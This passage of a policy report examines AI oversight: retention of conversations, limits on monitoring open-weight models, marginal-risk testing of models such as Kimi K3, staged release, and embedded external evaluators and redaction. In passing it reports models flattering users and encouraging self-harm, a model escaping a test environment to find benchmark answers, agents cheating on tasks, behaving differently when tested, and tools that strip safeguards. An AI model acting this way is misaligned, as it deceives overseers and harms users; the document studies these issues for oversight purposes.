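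But it would create another store of very sensitive conversations, and it could be slow. Companies might send it every doubtful case to avoid blame. A sensible division would let companies call the police directly in an emergency and send the body only the cases on which their reviewers disagree. The body should also publish how often its referrals turned out to be mistaken.

### How long should companies keep conversations?

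Limits on how long companies keep conversations protect users in a way that no reporting rule can, because nobody can steal, subpoena or misread a deleted conversation. Short limits also reduce the harm from a filter's mistakes, because an old false alarm can't resurface years later.

The drawback is that threats can develop slowly. If OpenAI had deleted everything after six months, the conversations behind the June ban would have been gone by February. The police would have lost evidence, and the families might never have learned that staff had debated a referral. A company also needs some record of a banned user to recognise a second account. Wrongly banned users need records too, since it is hard to appeal against a decision without the evidence.

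A single retention limit for all conversations is therefore a poor choice. A company could delete ordinary conversations after about a month, keep flagged ones for a year or two, and let only a few reviewers see the flagged ones. If a reviewer decided a flag was mistaken, the conversation would return to the shorter limit after any appeal period ended. The company could keep a few identifiers from banned accounts for longer than the conversations.

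Courts can still override a company's deletion schedule, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that would otherwise have been deleted. A law could help by requiring litigants to show why they need particular conversations before they can stop a company from deleting millions of others.

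## Can models with openly released weights be monitored?

OpenAI could flag and ban the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't control the copies other people download. Hosting sites, cloud companies, testers and researchers can still monitor part of what happens to the model, but hardly anyone can see what people do with private copies.

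### What the developer gives up

The company that runs a hosted model can log each request, check who the customer is, filter the answers and suspend the account. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machine. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but users can easily disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Users can also remove the model's internal safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on examples they choose.

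The developer also can no longer repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published the same year and which now has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it would protect only the people who chose to install it.

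Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that even harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own medical notes should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer's results may no longer apply.

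All these losses come from publishing the weights, not from openness about code, data or methods. Many open-weight models come without the rest. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Outsiders often get weights they can use without supervision, but not the data that would help them understand why the model behaves as it does.

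### Counting downloads

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Longpre and colleagues analysed the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out rarely used models, which gave 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

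*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones 723 million. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year.

These download counts show which models are spreading, but not how many people use them or for what. Automated software inflates the counts. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads the same small, outdated model as part of its routine tests. The counts can also understate use, since a bank that downloads a model once and gives it to 50,000 employees adds only one download. Hugging Face also can't count downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (individual weights), so the totals are a poor guide to the spread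 of the largest models.

### Counting altered models

Hosting sites also show some of the modifications people make. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Together they make up less than half a percent of the site's repositories.

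The number of models with their safeguards removed is growing fast. Until late 2025, removing safeguards took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then someone published a free tool that does it with a single command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Removing these models from a hosting site is difficult because the people who make them are different from those who copy them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 models persist elsewhere. Acting against the biggest copiers would probably still be more effective than pursuing over a thousand separate makers, although it would also remove many harmless models.

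10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use altered models. It used a language model to classify them, and labelled a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest included ordinary chatbots and tools for processing documents. The share labelled malicious is a rough estimate, because nobody checked the classifications against human judgements.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models. The two studies searched in different ways, so their totals don't show a trend. Both can count only published models, so they miss any that a criminal alters and keeps on a private computer. Such a criminal is more worrying than a hobbyist who uploads a model with "uncensored" in its name.

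### Cloud companies and incident reports

The largest models are hard to run on one's own hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users of such a model will therefore pay a cloud company to run it. That company can keep logs, filter answers and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model would.

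This makes cloud companies the best remaining place to monitor the most capable open models. Some usage figures already exist. Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, show the Chinese share of open-model use rising from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but thought its customers and selection of models were too unrepresentative. The figures also don't show whether people use the models to do harm.

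A customer who dislikes one company's monitoring can switch to another company, and some advertise weaker safeguards. Venice.ai, for instance, sells access to a model it commissioned that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Governments could require cloud companies to check for misuse, but a rich criminal group or a hostile state could still buy its own chips and run models on them. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

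Incident reports can reveal harm from any model, even one run privately. But cyberattacks are hard to trace to a particular model, and users can remove any labels from a model's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. Investigators may find the images, but they have no central log of requests to help identify who made them.

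### Why marginal risk is hard to measure

An open release is permanent, so it is important to estimate its marginal risk beforehand, the measure NTIA used in 2024. If a criminal can already get equally good help elsewhere, publishing one more model adds little risk.

OpenAI tried to estimate marginal risk before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared the model with three Chinese open models and with a version of its own closed model, o3, that did not refuse harmful requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The leading Chinese open models did about as well, so by this measure the release added very little risk.

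However, the comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, which OpenAI assumed would represent the most that a criminal could extract from a closed model. A criminal using the public version would have to get past its safeguards and might lose the account. Two models with the same score can therefore pose quite different risks, because a test of ability doesn't measure safeguards. As open models catch up with closed ones in ability, the difference in safeguards accounts for most of the marginal risk.

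The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that small increases add up. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores less than 5 points above the best open model on a hacking test. Ten releases in a row, each 4 points better than the last, would all pass, even though together they would raise the score by 40 points.

The tests may also be too imprecise for such a rule. On a test with 400 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 5 points in either direction.

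AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

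Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that an attempt at one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with either Anthropic model. Comparing only the models' scores also leaves out this cost difference, which is part of the marginal risk.

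### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, first offered the model through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI models for the British and American governments, examined it. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

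The results partly supported both sides of the argument. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20. But K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open model the testers had assessed, and it finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

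Moonshot published the weights on July 27 as planned. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported heated arguments in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. The worries went beyond hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

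A US ban could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese technology and penalise Moonshot if the accusations are true. It would do much less to prevent misuse. Attackers abroad would keep their copies, and so would any Americans willing to break the law. A ban might also stop American cloud companies from running the model, and US investigators can more easily get records from those companies than from foreign ones.

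### China's choice

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and users around the world. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because other people supply the computers to run the models.

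Webster doesn't think Beijing has settled the matter, though. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), similarly thinks China may decide some models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

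On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities. K3 is above that size. But the draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry's consultation period ran until November 15.

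Under the draft, a Chinese company could freely sell foreigners access to a powerful model but might need a licence to hand over the model itself. That makes sense as a safety policy, because the company can monitor how the model is used when it sells access but not after it hands the model over. It also makes sense as a trade policy, and the ministry cited both national security and the prevention of misuse. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so.

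Parameter counts are easy to check but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was far better at hacking than K3, even though it was a further-trained version of K3 and so presumably about the same size.

### Removing hacking material from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws.

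| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts undid only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, but they moved it from nearly 5 points above DeepSeek's model, which had the best open score in the table, to nearly 5 points below it. By Moonshot's standard the cuts worked, and on this test the release had little or no marginal risk. For anyone worried about total risk, it still matters that an open model's score rose from 33% to 81% in about three months.

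In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. But the scores come from a test that Moonshot designed and ran itself on the unaltered model. How well the cuts survive fine-tuning matters more.

Research is mixed on whether filtering a model's training data gives lasting protection. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which removing dangerous biology from the initial training data did, and one in which filtering made little difference for gpt-oss. They say it is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it presumably made its cuts after the model had acquired most of its basic knowledge. Cuts made at that stage are probably easier to reverse.

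### What open weights make possible

Publishing weights can help a careful deployer find ordinary failures, even though it makes it much harder for a developer to detect misuse. The clinics with the appointment agent had to worry that the developer might change the model without warning. If their supplier ran an open model on its own computers, it could keep the same version for years, log everything the agent did and keep patients' messages away from the developer.

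Open weights also help researchers, who can use them to study what happens inside a model. With a closed model, they can usually only send requests and read the answers. AISI's transparency team relies on open models for some of its work. Outsiders can also alter an open model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do, without asking the developer's permission.

Security teams can use an open model on a confidential system without sending data to another company. They can also adapt it to carry out requests that the leading closed models often refuse.

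Open weights also protect users from losing access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to PBS News. The restrictions were later lifted, but a foreign hospital that relied on one of those models would have had good reason to want its own copy. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government decides, although its owner may still depend on a few companies for newer versions.

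The case against publishing a model's weights is that publication can't be undone, while a developer that wrongly withholds them can still publish later. This doesn't justify keeping every model closed, since most are too weak to do much damage, and older or smaller ones can provide many of the benefits. A clinic summarising notes or a researcher studying an uncommon language seldom needs a model with the strongest hacking abilities. The argument for caution is strongest for a few models near the frontier, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to those to avoid burdening everyone else.

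### Releasing in stages, or later

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Moonshot did something similar with both models. K3 was available for 11 days before its weights were released, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days of launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on Hugging Face by November 5.

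Less than two weeks is too short to learn much from use. If problems occur at random and none appears in twelve days, we can be 95% confident only that they happen less than about once every four days. Ruling out a problem that occurs once a month would take about three months. In August, after its weights were public, K3 drew new scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

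A longer first stage would still miss some misuse. A criminal who knows that the weights will be released in November has no reason to risk being seen in October. Announcing the date also makes it embarrassing to change the plan, which defeats much of the purpose of staging the release. The developer should instead announce the conditions the model must meet before release.

Another approach is to publish only models that are behind the closed frontier, so that defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI describes the present lag of 4 to 7 months as preparation time, but even a somewhat longer lag would be too short for a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models would match them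 between August and November if the usual lag held. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether that will happen, and K3 was still well short in July.

Delaying the release of weights by a fixed period, such as a year, would give defenders more time and preserve most of the benefits for ordinary users. Companies would find it hard to keep to the delay voluntarily, because one that waits may lose its users to one that doesn't. The length of the delay should also depend on what the model can do, since a year is enough to repair many software flaws but not to prepare for an engineered epidemic.

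Testing before release is useful with either approach, provided the testers treat the model as an attacker would. They should remove its safeguards, fine-tune it on dangerous material and give it good tools, because someone will do all of this after publication. Tse and colleagues would also set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because open models have no filters or account bans to catch what the tests missed.

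The tests of K3 show that governments can do a useful assessment in a week, though the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The testers had no power to delay the release, and their report came out only four days before the weights. A licence that depended on such tests would give them that power. China's draft could move toward such a licence if officials based licences for large models less on size and more on what the models can do, as the clause on world-leading abilities would allow.

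## Can transparency coexist with effective oversight of powerful models?

The British and American testers of Kimi K3 could publish their scores without much worry, because Moonshot was about to publish the model itself. Deciding what to publish is harder with closed models. Full disclosure may help attackers and the company's rivals, but if overseers disclose nothing, nobody can check their work. Most people don't need the details that would do the most damage, which reduces the conflict.

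### What each audience needs to know

| Audience | What it needs | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The company's rules, test results, serious incidents, how many people use the model and how often safeguards fail | Exact settings would show people how to avoid detection |
| Regulators | The evidence behind safety claims, full incident reports, early news of dangerous abilities | Leaks could help attackers, and companies may stop looking for problems they would have to report |
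| Auditors | Unreleased models, training records, monitoring logs, conversations with staff | Trade secrets could reach a competitor |
| People a system affects | That AI played a part in their case, the main reasons, and how to appeal | Some would learn to game the system |

If the clinics' appointment agent treats a patient's urgent message as routine, the patient needs to know that software sorted it and whom to call. Knowing how the model was trained won't help her, but an auditor might need that information to find out why the agent went wrong.

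When deciding what to make public, it helps to separate results from settings. If a company announces that it reviews an account after two flags in a month, a careful criminal will stop after one. If it announces that its filter misses 5% of planted test cases, the criminal learns little, because he doesn't know which 5%. AI models complicate this slightly because developers train them on text from the internet, so a detailed public description of a test or monitor may end up in the training data of the next model it is meant to catch.

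METR discussed these trade-offs in a June 2025 note. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR warned that disclosure duties could expose competitive information or discourage developers from discovering risks. It suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

### What companies tell the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly survey, covers only what companies disclose publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. Thirty-four of its indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, and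 used AI agents for part of the search.

The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the method changed. The 2025 edition has new indicators and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But most companies that appeared in both years also dropped, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Some had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

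Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, how people use their main models and what effect that use has. They have an obvious commercial reason to hide their data and compute, and copyright lawsuits give them another reason to hide the data. Secrecy about use is much harder to defend. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many people in each country and industry use a model, and without those figures nobody can turn incident counts into rates.

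Companies publish plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model had already seen the questions.

A high score doesn't mean that a company's statements are true or that its models are safe. The index also covers little of what companies show regulators or auditors in private, where the biggest changes have come in 2026.

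### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

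METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic appeared three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work began in August, took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and included around fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no money, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have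 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to tell readers this and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

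A second METR publication from the same day makes a better case for access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

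Strictly, 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence wasn't false on that measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

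Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review prompted the statement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the pilot OpenAI announced on November 16 appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

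| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards success | One training run in the first phase |
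| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more material, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

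Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction, because it covers the risks that embedded assessors are best placed to find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found something similar in December, it could warn the board committee but not the public. The warning would still be valuable, since the committee could press OpenAI to act.

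Apollo has different conditions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Developers can offer this safeguard without revealing training secrets, and it lets readers give less weight to a report whose authors could see very little.

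### A weakness too dangerous to describe

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

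This was a reasonable way to divide the information. Hardly anyone needs the mathematics, and publishing the methods now would give attackers something to use while much of the internet still relies on the old algorithms. Every bank's IT department can use the advice that follows from the mathematics, which is to move to the newer standards sooner. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

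The secrecy still caused problems. People couldn't tell which systems were weak, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The public then learned part of the answer from the Financial Times, which reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could have named some unaffected algorithms themselves, although each one they named would also have narrowed an attacker's search.

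The public doesn't have to rely entirely on the two companies, which might both benefit from looking powerful. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Countries that aren't briefed may have to trust the British and US governments, even though their own banks may use the same algorithms.

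The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

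If Goldwasser is right, secrecy only gives people time to replace the old algorithms, and it is worthwhile only if they do so. The secrecy should also end at some point. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days before they publish. Publishing that soon would be reckless here because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years, but the companies could promise to publish once the most important systems have switched to new ones.

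### Who checks the checkers?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR's own disclosures support the claim that it is too close. It acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

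METR also depends on companies for access, and it admits that criticising their redactions could put that access at risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good working relationships shaped the exercise, which gave companies a "silent exit option". This lets a company withdraw without readers learning of it, even though the withdrawal may be the most revealing fact about that company.

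Still, METR has openly criticized the labs it reviews. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). It had also noticed that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It has since published on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it had for Anthropic's in March. METR also reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it shouldn't need a lab's money.

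Auditors can leak secrets too. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codenames (METR, 2026). Even so, it reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Each new auditor gives a hostile state another target, and a nonprofit will probably be easier to break into than a large AI company.

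Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, to carry out the accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies will pick their auditors a month before anyone knows what standards the auditors should apply. The commitments are also voluntary, and because each company chooses its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one.

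Accounting has long had to deal with auditors' conflicts of interest. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and required auditors to wait before taking certain jobs with their clients. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. AI auditing has no equivalent of the inspection board. The closest is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under.

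Bank supervisors solve the problem differently, because they work for the government and the bank can't make them leave. Hungary has proposed something closer to this, with EU teams inside the labs. The AI Office can already demand documents and test models, so a resident team would mainly help by noticing problems nobody had thought to ask about. But most of the leading labs are in the United States, and the Office's right to enter premises ends at the EU's borders.

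### Tests that need no permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and the company cannot redact the results. In early December, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), were at the high end.

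The gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between the better of them and OpenAI's model. A customer choosing between models learns more from this comparison than from a company-wide transparency score, and doesn't need access to any company's trade secrets to make it.

Outside tests miss what happens before release. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and a developer can train against scenarios it has seen. Gray Swan could guard against such training by keeping some scenarios private, but then readers would have to trust Gray Swan. Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. When several groups can repeat a test, readers also don't have to rely as much on any one group.

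### What redaction leaves the public to trust

A layered arrangement would make the rules and results public, keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details confidential, and have independent people verify that the details support the results. Laws such as California's already provide some of the public layer. But the public would still have to trust verifiers whose evidence it can't see. METR, one such verifier, wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check.

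How much this matters depends on what the auditor concludes. In an example with invented figures, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's safety claim is right. Both a strict and a lenient auditor would endorse 95% of correct claims, but the strict one would also endorse 20% of wrong claims and the lenient one 60%.

| After the audit | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
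| Chance that an endorsed claim is right (70% before) | 92% | 79% |
| Chance that a rejected claim is wrong (30% before) | 87% | 77% |

The lenient auditor's endorsement barely changes the reader's mind, but its rejection is nearly as informative as the strict auditor's, because a friendly auditor has little reason to invent a criticism. METR's finding that Anthropic understated the acceleration is therefore fairly credible even to someone who shares Gyges's doubts, while its agreement that the risk of catastrophe was low requires more trust. It is harder to tell whether the main estimate favors Anthropic, because rapid progress is worrying for safety but attractive to investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell them shares.

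A second auditor with the same access would help. If two lenient auditors both endorsed the claim, the reader's confidence would rise to about 85%, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes might be related if both feared losing access to the same company.

Auditors can also judge whether redactions are justified. In October 2025, METR reviewed both the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, METR reported Anthropic's reason for redacting material without endorsing it. A careful reader can learn something from that difference, but a clear verdict on each important redaction would be more useful.

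Most commercial redactions should also expire. Training methods improve so quickly that details from October 2026 will probably be worth much less to a competitor in two years. Outsiders could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of the redacted material now, so that any later change could be detected. Details that would help someone build a weapon might have to stay secret for much longer.

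The company that benefits from a redaction usually makes the final decision on it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which is better than having no appeal, but both are part of OpenAI. A regulator with access to the full text would be a better judge. It could let a company redact a training method but not the evidence that a model had crossed a safety threshold.
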